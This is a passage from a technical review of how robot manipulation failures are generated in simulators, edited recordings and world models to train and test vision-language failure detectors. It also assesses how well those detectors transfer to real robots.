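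1. It picks a pose P from the failed movement, starting at the tenth step because earlier deviations are hard to see.
2. It picks a pose Q from the correct version of the same movement. It avoids the last three steps, since a direct jump to the end could make the gripper hit the object.
3. It records the difference between P and Q as the recovery action. This consists of seven numbers that cover position, rotation and gripper.
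4. It runs the task again through A, P, Q, B, C and D, and keeps the recovery only if the task now succeeds.

The last step repeats the same failure with one change, which is easy only in a simulator. This shows that the recovery works from that pose in that scene.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM with 7 billion parameters on 131,000 pairs of failures and recoveries and 56,000 examples of normal operation, which they collected from three tasks: picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. The data covered failure types unevenly. Of the 23,544 failures in the picking task, only 189 were rotations and none were vertical offsets.

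On 1,712 test examples with new cube positions, the model's verdict was correct 91% of the time, and it named the exact failure type and axis 84% of the time. GPT-4o's verdict was correct 70% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash's 62%. Qwen2.5-VL always answered "no failure" and scored 24%, so 76% of the examples must have been failures. Answering "failure" every time would have scored higher than both GPT-4o and Gemini. The fine-tuned model did clearly better than that, but it was tested on the same tasks and failure types it was trained on.

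In a more demanding test, the model checked for a failure every ten steps while a policy ran and, if it found one, moved the arm itself to recover. The average success rate of a weak policy, OpenVLA, rose from 14.7% to 37.3%. Two stronger policies improved from 78.7% to 82.7% and from 90.7% to 98.7%. On a robot arm absent from the model's training data, the success rate rose from 85.3% to 92.0%.

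These policies made their own mistakes, so the gains are evidence that the training carried over to failures that nobody had injected. But the evidence is limited. The success rates for single tasks are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 attempts each. A gain of 20 points on one task would then mean five more successes. Lin and colleagues also compared the monitor only with no help. They observed that it often nudged a stuck arm, and nudges at random moments might have produced some of the same improvement.

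### Larger datasets and unfamiliar scenes

In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded 8,960 failures and 1,160 successes across 14 simulated tasks. They replaced part of each expert script with code that makes a specific error: skipping a step, choosing the wrong object, getting the position or angle wrong, gripping too weakly, or acting at the wrong time, which would cover a hand that releases the reel too early. Their model, trained only on simulated data, scored between 82 and 85 out of 100 on each kind of simulated task, but 69 on real recordings. These scores are averages over eight kinds of question. On failure detection alone, general-purpose models slightly outperformed it on the real recordings.

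Failures make up 89% of the simulated runs in *RoboFAC*. Navasardyan and colleagues later found that the model trained on this mix reported a failure almost regardless of the input, possibly because so few of its training examples were successes.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LabRobFail*, measured how much a detector's performance falls when the objects and scenes change within the same simulator. They simulated robots in chemistry laboratories and injected faults at three levels. Some faults disturb the arm's target poses and gripper commands, others change physical properties such as friction, mass and the viscosity of liquids, and the rest reorder steps or swap objects. The dataset contains more than 20,000 runs and 11 failure types. The table compares the fine-tuned detector with its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

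| Test conditions | Base model, failure detected | Fine-tuned model, failure detected | Fine-tuned model, correct frame of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 59.5% | 90.8% | 77.2% |
| New scenes | 68.3% | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| New objects | 64.9% | 79.2% | 60.2% |
| New scenes and objects | 62.8% | 71.0% | 41.4% |

When both scenes and objects are new, the advantage from fine-tuning falls from 31 points to 8. The model becomes even less reliable at finding the frame in which the failure occurs, which matters for a monitor that has to act in time. These losses occur in simulation, so real cameras and real physics don't contribute to them.

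### Starting from a hazard analysis

FailGen's list came from recorded failures, so it is likely to omit hazards that are rarely recorded. Odinokov and Yavorskiy instead start from possible harm, first listing the things to protect without excluding any as unimportant. In March 2026 they proposed turning each chain of events they identify into simulated training data.

An engineer first builds a digital twin, a detailed 3D model of the robot and its workplace, and programs a fault into it, such as a blocked sensor or a failed cooling system. The simulator then generates thousands of variations in lighting, camera position, human pose, obstructing objects and sensor noise. Because it has the position of every object, it can label scenes automatically, for example by flagging an imminent collision or drawing a box around a region of unsafe proximity.

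In the kindergarten example, a local rule requires the robot to place objects at least 10 cm from the edge of a table. The simulator varies the table, the can and the lighting, and labels each placement as safe or as an edge violation. These labels record whether the robot obeyed the rule, not whether the can would have fallen. A heavy can 9 cm from the edge counts as a hazard, while a light one at 11 cm is labeled safe even if a child could knock it off by bumping the table.

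Odinokov and Yavorskiy report no trained or measured detector, so nobody can yet say whether their approach catches more failures than a list like FailGen's. Its main advantage is that it makes engineers consider harms they have never seen and lets auditors check which ones the engineers considered. It works less well for harms with no single fault to inject, such as when warehouse robots block one another while each works correctly. For such cases, Odinokov and Yavorskiy suggest simulating many warehouse layouts and watching for deadlocks.

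They also propose that regulators use the training datasets to test the finished system. This would be a weak test, because any hazard the analysis overlooked would be missing from both training and testing, and the detector could pass without ever encountering it.

### What a simulator can measure

A simulator's exact record of the scene is useful for research as well as for labelling. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied runs that a simulated robot wrongly logged as successes. A two-armed robot followed a script to either pass a cube from one arm to the other or insert a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted the object slightly and changed its friction before running the script. The robot logged a success if its joint readings passed a simple check, and the simulator's record of the object's position gave the true outcome. Of the 500 logged successes for each task,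 238 cube transfers and 159 insertions had actually failed.

A detector that used only joint speeds caught 97% of the false successes in the transfer task and 65% in the insertion task. One that used three measurements from the final camera image caught 99% and 94%. On real robots, someone would have to check every outcome by hand to make the same comparison. Simulators also make experiments repeatable, so Lin and colleagues could start a policy from the same cube positions with and without their monitor.

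The joint-speed detector may perform worse on a real robot because the simulated sensors had no noise. In the first 100 steps of the transfer task, the average reading differed by only about 0.001 between good and failed runs. The detector could use this difference because the spread within each group was equally small. If the readings follow bell curves and the two groups are the same size, a single threshold on this feature would classify about 69% of runs correctly. If a real sensor added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, accuracy would drop to about 52%, barely better than guessing. Bedi therefore treats the joint-speed results as upper bounds.

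Simulated tests also cannot show how often each failure occurs in use. Even a realistic mix of failure types, like the one in Pacaud and colleagues' data, would not be enough to show whether a detector works, because two failures of the same type can look very different.

### Marks left by the construction procedure

If a program disturbs every run in the failure class and none in the success class, any side effect of the program, such as a jerk where the altered movement joins the original one, predicts the label perfectly. A detector tends to learn whatever cue separates the classes most easily, so it may learn to recognise the jerk and ignore the failure. A test set made by the same program contains the same jerks and will not reveal the mistake.

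Navasardyan and colleagues raise this objection to most existing failure benchmarks. They point out that ordinary failures are often less obvious, such as when a peg stops just short of insertion or a part is released slightly too early.

The objection applies directly to *FailSafe*. Its program keeps a disturbed run only if the task fails, and its examples of success come from undisturbed runs, so a detector that recognised only the disturbance could score perfectly. FailGen's slips all occur after the same delay. A detector trained on video could learn that delay, but AHA receives only keyframes. FailGen's position errors of up to half a metre are also much larger than the near misses that Navasardyan and colleagues describe.

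Traces can be misleading when they occur in manufactured failures but not in natural ones. A gripper that stays open is not misleading in this way, because it looks much the same whether a program or a broken motor is responsible.

One remedy is to include disturbed runs that succeed, so that signs of a disturbance appear in both classes and are less useful as a shortcut. Bedi disturbed the objects and let the physics determine the outcome so that a detector could not learn a rule for editing labels. Of the 500 transfers in the dataset, 262 succeeded despite the disturbance. *DenseReward* (2026) likewise includes runs in which the robot hits something, recovers and finishes the task.

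Wang and colleagues generated successful and failed runs in pairs under identical conditions. Pairing prevents a detector from guessing the label from the background or camera angle, but it does not remove marks left by the disturbance, which is the main remaining difference between the two runs.

Other researchers filter their data. Ye and colleagues discard runs with sudden joint jumps or unexpected collisions, and *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) screens generated video for visible artifacts. Filters remove only the artifacts their designers thought to look for, and some artifacts are subtle. In Bedi's insertion task, the scripted controller knew the peg's true position and steered towards it, so the arm's path varied with the starting position, which was related to the outcome. The failures were physically genuine, but the detector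 could use a pattern that a different controller might not produce.

A stronger test would train a detector on one program's failures and test it on another's, or leave an entire failure type out of training. None of the simulated detection tests described here did either. FailGen produced AHA's failures in both simulators, Lin and colleagues changed only the cube positions, and Wang and colleagues changed the objects and scenes.

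## Simulation-trained detectors tested on real robot recordings

A detector that has learned only the artifacts of one method of constructing failures should lose its advantage on failures from other sources. Two research groups tested this on real robot recordings. Pacaud and colleagues trained *Guardian* on simulated failures and on edited real recordings, separately and together. The other group trained I-FailSense, a smaller detector, on successful runs paired with the wrong instruction. In both projects, training on simulated data alone brought little benefit on real footage, but adding real footage to the training data helped. The results differ on whether simulated data are still useful once real footage is available.

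### How *Guardian*'s training failures are made

*Guardian* checks plans before the robot moves, as well as each completed step. To check a plan, it receives the task, the proposed list of steps and a picture of the scene. The training data therefore need to include both planning failures and execution failures.

Generating planning failures requires no robot. A language model produces three types by slightly altering a correct plan so that one step uses the wrong object, puts the right object in the wrong place or comes at the wrong time. Simple rules produce the other two types by deleting a necessary step or making two steps contradict each other. For example, a plan for putting a cube in a drawer might be missing the step that opens the drawer.

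Pacaud and colleagues created execution failures in simulation by altering scripted runs of 52 RLBench tasks. Their program picks a step at random and disturbs it, for example by leaving the gripper open or moving it slightly to one side of the object.

Recorded movements cannot be altered, so Pacaud and colleagues created failures from real footage mostly by editing the text. They started with successful demonstrations from BridgeData V2, a large public collection. Given the original instruction and a list of visible objects, a language model wrote a new instruction that the images did not satisfy. Alternatively, a rule swapped a preposition, so that a run in which the robot put a spoon in a pot might become a failed attempt to put it beside the pot. Other examples kept the instruction but showed the first image twice, as if nothing had happened. Pacaud and colleagues also created about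 20% more successes by swapping the first and last images and reversing the instruction, which turned opening a drawer into closing it.

The real half of the dataset has real cameras, objects and lighting, but its failures are as artificial as the simulated ones because an operator made the robot fail on purpose.

Since November 2026 the combined dataset has been called GuardianFail-36k. About 18,000 simulated and 13,000 edited examples are for training, and the other 6,000 are for validation and testing.

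Each example also comes with a reasoning trace, a short written argument that leads to the verdict. A larger VLM writes the trace from the images, the object positions and the reason for the failure. For an execution check, the trace describes the first image, then the last, and then compares them with the instruction. Training on traces raised average accuracy from 0.81 to 0.83 on execution and from 0.78 to 0.84 on planning. Writing out the reasoning takes 4.3 seconds per check, compared with 0.7 seconds for answering directly. A version trained on traces that answered directly kept nearly all of the accuracy gain at the faster speed.

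### Simulated data, edited real data, or both

Pacaud and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model, InternVL3-8B, on each half of the data separately and on both together, then tested each version on three sets of real recordings not used in training. RoboFail is the set of staged mistakes on which AHA was also tested. For UR5-Fail, the group ran the 3D-LOTUS++ policy on a real arm with three cameras and labelled the outcome of each step by hand. This is the policy whose simulated failures they had compared with their synthetic ones. RoboVQA contains questions about long tasks. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, averaged over planning and execution where a set has both.

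| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulated failures only | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Edited real recordings only | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The base model's average score across the three sets is 0.71. Simulated failures alone lower it to 0.69 and edited recordings alone raise it to 0.72, but the two together raise it to 0.82.

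The combined set may do better partly because it is the largest of the three. Pacaud and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the amount of training data, and they did not test a mixture cut down to the size of one of its component sets. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training on 18,000 simulated examples left the average slightly below where it started, so it is hard to see why 13,000 more simulated examples would raise it by 13 points.

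Another possibility is that mixing the two kinds of data makes shortcuts less useful. A repeated image reveals a failure in the edited recordings, and a disturbed movement reveals one in the simulator. Neither cue works on both kinds of data, whereas comparing the scene with the instruction does. This would fit the results, but nobody has tested it, and a large model could learn one shortcut for rendered images and another for real ones.

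Small differences in the table are weak evidence. An earlier version of the paper reports 0.74 on UR5-Fail for training on simulated failures alone, which is one point above the base model instead of one point below. That version also includes a run with 600 extra training examples from the UR5 robot itself, which raised the score on UR5-Fail from 0.83 to 0.85 but lowered it on RoboFail from 0.78 to 0.74.

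### Smaller gains on natural failures

Most of *Guardian*'s gain over its base model on RoboFail and UR5-Fail comes from planning questions. RoboFail has 153 execution questions and only 30 planning questions, but each group counts for half of the score. *Guardian* answered about five more planning questions correctly than its base model, and those five account for roughly two thirds of its gain on RoboFail. Planning contributes about 70% of the gain on UR5-Fail, where the planning failures came from the same generator as the training data.

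Execution failures are a better test of whether a detector can recognise what happened to a real object. The next table lists the scores for execution failures separately, using results from the earlier version of the paper.

| Model | Simulated | Edited real | Staged on a real robot | Natural, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| *Guardian* | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
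| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuning adds 24 points on simulated failures, 19 on edited recordings, 9 on staged failures and 6 on natural ones. The less a test set resembles the training data, the smaller the gain. UR5-Fail has only 140 execution questions, which gives each score a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the 6-point gain is uncertain. Two much larger general-purpose models with no failure training scored slightly higher than *Guardian* on the natural failures, although *Guardian* beat both by at least 20 points in the simulator. Simulated results alone are therefore a poor guide to choosing between these models.

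Navasardyan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they independently retested *Guardian*. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 on failures edited from BridgeData but averaged 0.63 across their sources.

Pacaud and colleagues also pooled their three test sets with RoboFail to analyse the errors. *Guardian* caught 76% of execution failures, with a false alarm rate of 9%. It flagged 96% of the cases in which nothing had happened, but some of these contain the same image twice, which almost never occurs on a real robot because the arm moves and the camera adds noise. It caught 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes, but only 61% of cases in which the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong place or state. In one example, a pot should have been below a burner but ended up above it. The model detected that the pot had moved to the correct burner, but not that it was on the wrong side.

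With a 9% false alarm rate at each step and independent errors, 43% of faultless six-step tasks would trigger at least one false alarm.

Most of the mistakes seem to come from perception. A person read 300 reasoning traces and marked where the first error occurred in each one that reached a wrong verdict. That error was an inaccurate description of the images in 68% of wrong verdicts on RoboFail, 75% on UR5-Fail, and 93% on RoboVQA. In all 300 traces, the verdict agreed with the written analysis. Pacaud and colleagues left the base model's visual encoder unchanged during training, so the failure data could change how the model used image features but not the features themselves.

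The number of cameras and the image format matter for the same reason. In simulation, a model that received four camera views as separate images scored 0.81 on execution, while one that received them in a single grid, the format AHA uses, scored 0.72. The grid shrinks each view, and small details of a grasp are lost first.

### *Guardian* as a verifier on a real robot

An imperfect detector can still be useful if its alarms lead to successful retries. Pacaud and colleagues connected *Guardian* to 3D-LOTUS++ so that the robot replanned or repeated the step when *Guardian* flagged a failure. On ten unfamiliar simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 0.45 to 0.54.

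They also tried three new tasks on the UR5 arm: putting food in a box, arranging fruit on coloured plates and stacking cups. In half of the attempts, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot was working. The earlier version of the paper reports five attempts per condition with the verifier and five without. In undisturbed attempts, the robot stacked the cups five times out of five with the verifier and four without it, and arranged the fruit three times in both cases. When a person interfered, it stacked the cups twice with the verifier and never without it. Across the three tasks, the verifier raised the success rate by 0 to 20 percentage points in undisturbed attempts and by 20 to 80 in disturbed ones.

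The November 2026 version raises the number of attempts to 20 per condition. The verifier again helped most when someone disturbed the objects. Even with 20 attempts, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points could easily be due to chance when the success rate is near one half.

These trials are encouraging but weak evidence that simulated training works. Before the earlier trials, Pacaud and colleagues fine-tuned *Guardian* on recordings from the same robot and cameras. The failure is also unusually obvious when a person moves a cup mid-task, and almost any check followed by a second attempt would help. A comparison with a robot that retries at random would show how much of the improvement depends on the detector's ability to recognise failures.

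### I-FailSense: the right movement for the wrong instruction

I-FailSense uses a narrower definition of failure. Its training failures are all successful runs paired with an instruction that the robot did not carry out. In one example, the robot turns a pink cube to the right when the instruction was to turn it left. The footage looks normal, so the detector has to compare the movement with the instruction. The method creates these failures without disturbing any runs, so the footage contains no traces of a disturbance.

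The detector uses PaliGemma2-mix, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on such pairs from the CALVIN simulator. It combines the outputs of small classifiers, or heads, attached to several of the model's inner layers. The heads are meant to capture the different information in early and late layers, some of which may not reach the final answer. With one camera, accuracy on new CALVIN examples was 47% for the base model, 86% after fine-tuning and 91% with the heads. With two cameras, the full detector reached 88%.

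The developers then tested I-FailSense on a different kind of failure from a different simulator, which the studies of disturbed runs had not done. They followed FailGen's recipe to make 400 failed runs in RLBench, about 85% of which were physical errors such as slips and missed grasps. I-FailSense flagged 89%, although its training had included no physical errors. AHA had reached about 70% on its own version of the test. The developers suggest that detecting both kinds of failure requires the same comparison between movement and instruction.

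That explanation is plausible, but all 400 runs were failures, so a detector that tended to report failure would also score well, as in AHA's tests. The tests on real recordings give a reason to suspect this tendency.

For those tests, the developers used DROID, a large collection of real robot demonstrations. They again created failures by pairing demonstrations with the wrong instructions, and set aside 276 examples, half of them successes. They trained three versions of the heads, on simulated data, real data or both. All three used the same VLM, which had been fine-tuned in simulation. The table gives results with two cameras; the last two columns were calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

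| Detector | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51% | 75% | 28% |
| I-FailSense, simulated heads | 62% | 32% | 92% |
| I-FailSense, heads trained on both | 68% | 51% | 86% |
| I-FailSense, real heads | 74% | 70% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no failure training | 75% | 60% | 91% |

With one camera, accuracy was 56% for the simulated heads, 66% for the heads trained on both and 71% for the real heads.

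The I-FailSense evaluation counts a run that matches its instruction as positive, so its recall is the share of successes the detector accepts, not the share of failures it flags. A recall of 0.32 therefore means that the simulation-trained version labelled 68% of real successes as failures. I-FailSense draws the opposite conclusion in its discussion, that this version struggles to recognise real failures. If the calculation actually counted failures as positives, the last two columns would swap and the detector would miss 68% of failures. The accuracy is 62% in either case.

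Under the stated definition, training in simulation reversed the base model's bias without much improving its ability to tell successes from failures. The base model classified 73% of the real runs as successes, while the simulation-trained detector classified 80% of them as failures. The detector seems to have treated real footage as a sign of failure regardless of what the robot did. A robot that stopped at every alarm would interrupt two thirds of its successful runs.

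Navasardyan and colleagues later tested the CALVIN-trained detector on their own collection and measured a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance.

### Why simulated data helped one detector and hurt the other

For I-FailSense, adding simulated examples to the real ones lowered accuracy from 74% to 68% with two cameras, and from 71% to 66% with one. For Guardian, adding simulated failures to edited recordings raised the average from 0.72 to 0.82. Several differences between the studies could explain why the effects were opposite.

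I-FailSense's real heads were trained on about 6,000 DROID examples and tested on more DROID examples with the same kind of failure. When a detector already has plenty of examples from the domain where it will work, adding data from elsewhere can pull it away from the best solution for that domain, as Ben-David and colleagues predict in their analysis of weighted mixtures. *Guardian*, by contrast, was tested on robots and rooms that appeared in neither half of its training data, and a wider range of examples is more valuable in that situation.

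Guardian and I-FailSense also differ in what their simulated data added. Guardian's supplied missed grasps and open grippers, which editing an instruction can't produce. I-FailSense's supplied more mismatched instructions, which the real data already covered, in less realistic images. This fits the theoretical prediction that variety matters more than quantity.

Which part of the model learned from the mixture may also matter. *Guardian*'s mixed data changed the language model itself. In I-FailSense, the language model trained on simulation first, and only the small heads trained on real footage. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) suggests that this order is a disadvantage. In its experiments, robot policies trained on simulated and real data together succeeded in 93% of attempts at a nut-assembly task, against 77% for policies trained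 on simulation first and real data afterwards. On two mug tasks, the rates were 50% against 22%, and 26% against 23%.

I-FailSense argues that training in simulation still gave the model useful internal features. The results can't confirm this because no version was trained on real data from the start. Qwen2.5-VL, an off-the-shelf model with about twice as many parameters, matched the paper's best detector without any training on failures.

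Neither study establishes whether detectors need natural failures in their training data or only real images. The detectors improved when trained on real footage with manufactured failures. The only natural failures in any of the training sets were some of the 600 extra UR5 examples, and their effect was small and mixed. Real images may therefore matter more than natural failures, which would make training data easier to collect, since footage of successful runs is plentiful. But the detectors' modest scores on natural failures could also mean that they needed more of those failures in training.

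### Newer experiments on the choice of failure data

The most direct comparison of failure sources comes from reward models, which score how far an attempt has progressed so that a policy can learn from the score. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, fine-tuned one such model on failures from four sources:

- movements that a person produced by guiding the robot's arm, which the robot then replayed on camera
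- attempts by a policy on the real robot
- videos of a person making mistakes by hand
- scripted failures in a simulated copy of the real scene

They then used the models to train a policy on a real arm for three tasks, with 20 test attempts at each. The average success rate was 40% with the unadapted reward model and between 60% and 73% with the adapted models. Guided movements gave the highest rate, but with only 60 attempts per model, the gap between the best and worst sources could be due to chance. Simulated failures raised the success rate on a pouring task from 35% to 60%.

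This is better than *Guardian*'s result with simulated failures alone, probably because the simulator contained a reconstruction of the actual scene and the training data also included successful demonstrations by the real robot. Since the real demonstrations were successes and nearly all of the simulated runs were failures, a model could learn to treat rendered images as a sign of failure, a cue that is useless on a real camera. The reward model evidently helped anyway, though the policy did not depend on it alone, because a person also labeled whether each attempt succeeded.

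Adding more simulated failures did not always improve the results. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had about 30 simulated runs per task, but their best model used ten. They also found that scores on recorded attempts only loosely predicted how well a policy would learn. In the pouring task, the simulation-trained model's scores were close to the unadapted model's, but it produced one of the larger gains on the robot.

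Editing real recordings can also add useful variety to the training data. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on real policy attempts and successful demonstrations. The model did well on further attempts from the same source but poorly elsewhere. Adding mismatched instructions and clips that stop before the task is finished substantially improved its performance elsewhere and left its performance on the original source almost unchanged.

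Even a large and varied training set does not guarantee transfer to new robots and laboratories. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter judge on 52,598 recorded attempts, including real policy failures, demonstrations and simulated runs. It created additional failures by pairing recordings with the wrong instructions and by cutting successful attempts short. On a type of robot arm represented in training, the judge's balanced accuracy was 95%, against 88% for the base model. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside the robot-specific training data, it was 78%, against 79% for the base model.

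During training on some of the sources, Chen's method used a penalty to keep the new model's answers close to those of the base model. Without this penalty, the probability that the judge ranked a success above a failure in the unfamiliar recordings fell from 0.89 to 0.85. Fine-tuning can apparently damage general abilities that the base model already had, and such a penalty limits the loss. This damage may help explain why simulated data alone lowered *Guardian*'s score on RoboVQA by nine points. The comparison with and without the penalty used only one training run of each version.

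None of these studies varies the share of simulated failures while keeping the total number fixed, though similar experiments exist for robot policies. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) trained a policy on 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, varying the weight given to each from 0.1 to 0.9. The policy did best near 0.5, and relying too heavily on real data hurt more than relying too heavily on simulation. In a related test on a plug-insertion task, policies that started from real demonstrations alone succeeded 47% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 60% for simulated demonstrations alone and 70% for both. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* places the best mixing ratio lower, between 0.016 and 0.3, so there is no standard ratio even for policies.

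Detectors may need a different balance of simulated and real data than policies do, because a policy learns mainly from successes and a detector also has to learn what failure looks like. GuardianFail-36k is large enough to test this directly. A developer could train each detector on 12,000 examples, vary the simulated share from none to all, repeat each run several times, and test every detector on natural execution failures from robots absent from the training data. If an even mixture still scored ten points higher, the amount of training data could not explain the benefit.

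## Failures and hazards made with image and video generators

Edited recordings look real but contain no physical failure, and simulated failures look artificial. A video generator might produce realistic footage of a failure. Unlike a simulator, however, it has no physics engine to calculate whether an object falls, so it draws whatever its training makes likely.

### Moving a recorded failure into another scene

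*FailureGen*, the method that Santhosh and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, starts from failures that really happened. It takes the robot's motion from a failed recording, the donor, and inserts it into a successful recording, the host. A world model then generates a video of the result. For the reel task, the work had five steps:

1. The group adapted NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano world model to 66 real episodes, 29 of which contained a failure. In half of the training examples, the model received the first images and the robot's motion and predicted the video. In the other half, it received the video and predicted the motion, which was meant to tie changes in the picture more closely to movements of the arms.
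2. A labelling program built on vision-capable language models went through the recordings in overlapping windows and marked when each failure began and ended.
3. The donor's motion replaced the host's at the same stage of the task. It started from the host's arm position, with a transition at each join. For each arm, the motion data consisted of changes in position and rotation plus the gripper's state. The method can also shift the movement in space, so that the object lands somewhere else.
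4. The world model received the host's first image and the altered motion, and generated the next 3.2 seconds at five images per second. The accompanying text described the task without mentioning a failure.
5. The labelling program marked what the finished video showed, and people checked it.

The last step matters because a movement that drops a reel in one scene may not drop it in another. Santhosh and colleagues paired 27 donors with two hosts each and generated every pairing twice, which gave 108 videos. They selected 75 clips that showed a failure, of which 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one. Labels based on the intended failure would have been wrong for those six clips and for any video in which the robot kept hold of the reel.

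In one example, the donor video shows a reel being dropped outside a bin, while the host video shows a blue reel being carried safely. The generated video keeps the host's blue reel and surroundings, but the reel falls onto the table.

### The test on the reel task

The group trained detectors on the 66 real episodes, with and without the 75 generated clips, and tested them on recordings from a separate session with the real robot. The test set had 41 clean episodes and 33 with a total of 36 failures. A failure counted as detected if an alarm fell within its marked interval. Two of the detectors used only real data and had the same failure examples, but one had five normal examples per failure example and the other had one.

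| Training | Failures detected | Average precision | Clean episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25 of 36 | 0.04 | 41 of 41 |
| Real data, 1 normal example per failure example | 21 of 36 | 0.31 | 4 of 41 |
| Real data, 5 normal examples per failure example | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real data and generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

The detector trained with generated clips caught every slip and every handover drop. Its three misses were all failed pickups. Recall rose and false alarms fell. Because the test used only real recordings of natural failures, these results are better evidence than any test on generated video.

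The test is small, however. The 95% confidence interval for recall is roughly 78 to 97% with the generated clips and 62 to 88% without them. Comparing these intervals is a crude check because both detectors were tested on the same 36 failures. Suppose the detector trained with generated clips caught every failure the other did, plus five more. If the two were equally good, all five differences would still favor the same detector one time in 16. The same calculation applies to the five clean episodes in which only the real-data detector raised an alarm. Even with no false alarms in 41 episodes, the underlying false alarm rate could be about 7%, well above the 1% that Mitash and colleagues give as a typical warehouse limit.

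Differences in training are a bigger problem. The real-data detector went from 21 detected failures to 28 when the group changed the ratio of normal to failure examples and the length of training. That gain of seven is larger than the gap of five between the best real-data detector and the one trained with generated clips, which had its own ratio and training length. A fairer comparison would use the same settings for both detectors, repeat the real failures until both had the same number of failure examples, and train each version several times. The alarm thresholds add more uncertainty, because the group set them on 14 recordings, only six of which contained a failure.

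Santhosh and colleagues also corrected some test labels and excluded some recordings after inspecting false positives. They scored every detector against the same final labels. However, reviewing false positives can show that an alarm was correct but cannot uncover a missed failure, so it tends to favour the detector whose alarms the reviewers inspected. They do not say which detector that was.

In one recording the robot dropped the reel during transport, and the group excluded the recording because this failure was not on its list. The exclusion is especially unfortunate because a detector trained on manufactured failures should be tested on natural failures of types missing from its training.

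The detector could also have learned to associate generated pictures with failure, because all 128 training examples taken from the generated clips showed a failure, while every normal example was real. This cannot explain the extra detections on real recordings, but it could explain some of the drop in false alarms, since such a detector would be more inclined to treat real pictures as normal.

### A second test, and a task that hardly improved

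The second study used three tasks from ViFailback, a dataset of robot manipulation failures. Santhosh and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of the Qwen3-VL model on real recordings, again with and without generated videos, and tested them on other real recordings. The table shows recall with and without the generated videos.

| Task | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a black box | 93.3% → 100% | 98.3% → 100% |
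| Put a vial and a test tube in a rack | 53.3% → 53.3% | 43.3% → 48.3% |
| Open a drawer, insert a can, close it | 82.5% → 96.7% | 94.2% → 96.7% |

The smaller model gained most on the drawer task. On the rack task, its accuracy stayed at 58.5%, and the larger model's rose from 49.6% to 54.1%.

The models were not guessing, although those accuracies look close to chance. All the published scores fit a test set of 135 recordings per task, of which 120 were failures. If that was the test set, both models classified all 15 successes correctly in every task, and on the rack task they missed about half of the failures. The smaller model's balanced accuracy would then be 0.77, and the larger one's would have risen from 0.72 to 0.74. A model that labeled every recording a failure would have had an accuracy of 89% and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

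The rack task depends on whether a thin tube is in its slot or just beside it, a difference that may be too small for the detector to detect or for the world model to render. The group chose the three tasks after an initial screening, so the gains may not be typical of the whole dataset.

### Disturbing a successful run inside a world model

*FailureGen* needs at least one real example of each kind of failure, but Dream2Fix, the method in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, needs none. It starts with successful real demonstrations, changes the robot's actions around the moment when the gripper opens or closes, and uses a world model called Ctrl-World to generate video of the outcome. FailGen does the same thing with a simulator instead of a video generator.

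In the four kinds of change, the gripper closes late, closes too weakly, stays open, or approaches the object from slightly to one side. The developers chose these because current world models can reproduce them reliably, so the list reflects what the generator can produce as well as how robots fail.

Four automatic checks then filter the videos:

- A VLM compares the generated clip with the original success and judges whether the task really fails and whether the picture is free of severe distortions.
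- A second model estimates the arm's movement from the generated images, and the program rejects the clip if this differs too much from the movement it requested.
- A third model estimates the joint angles, and the program rejects movements that are too fast, too abrupt or beyond the joints' limits.
- A tracker follows a grid of points through the video to find flicker, sudden jumps and objects that change shape.

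More than 120,000 pairs of a failure and its correction passed the filters. Because the program itself changed the action, it can write the correction automatically, for example "move two steps left and three steps forward before grasping". A VLM trained on these pairs gave the right correction 81.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for an earlier baseline. When a real robot followed the model's corrections without further training, it recovered in 46% of cases. These figures measure how well failures are corrected, so they are not comparable with *FailureGen*'s detection scores.

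Two of the four checks concern only the robot's arm. The point tracker covers the whole picture but detects only incoherent motion, so it can overlook a cup that rises smoothly with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. Only the VLM checks whether the object did what it should have.

In *WFM-Eval*, Khose, Zhang and colleagues found that no single vision-language model reliably judged whether a generated robot video showed a completed task. Different models erred in opposite directions, and combining their judgments did not cancel the errors. *FailureGen* relies on language models for labels, but people check the videos afterwards, which is feasible for 108 clips but much harder for 120,000.

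### Whether world models show failures truthfully

Most robot recordings show successes, so a world model trained on them may learn that a gripper above a cup usually ends up holding it, and generate that outcome even when the requested movement would miss. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency optimism bias and defines it as the share of failure-causing actions for which the model predicts success.

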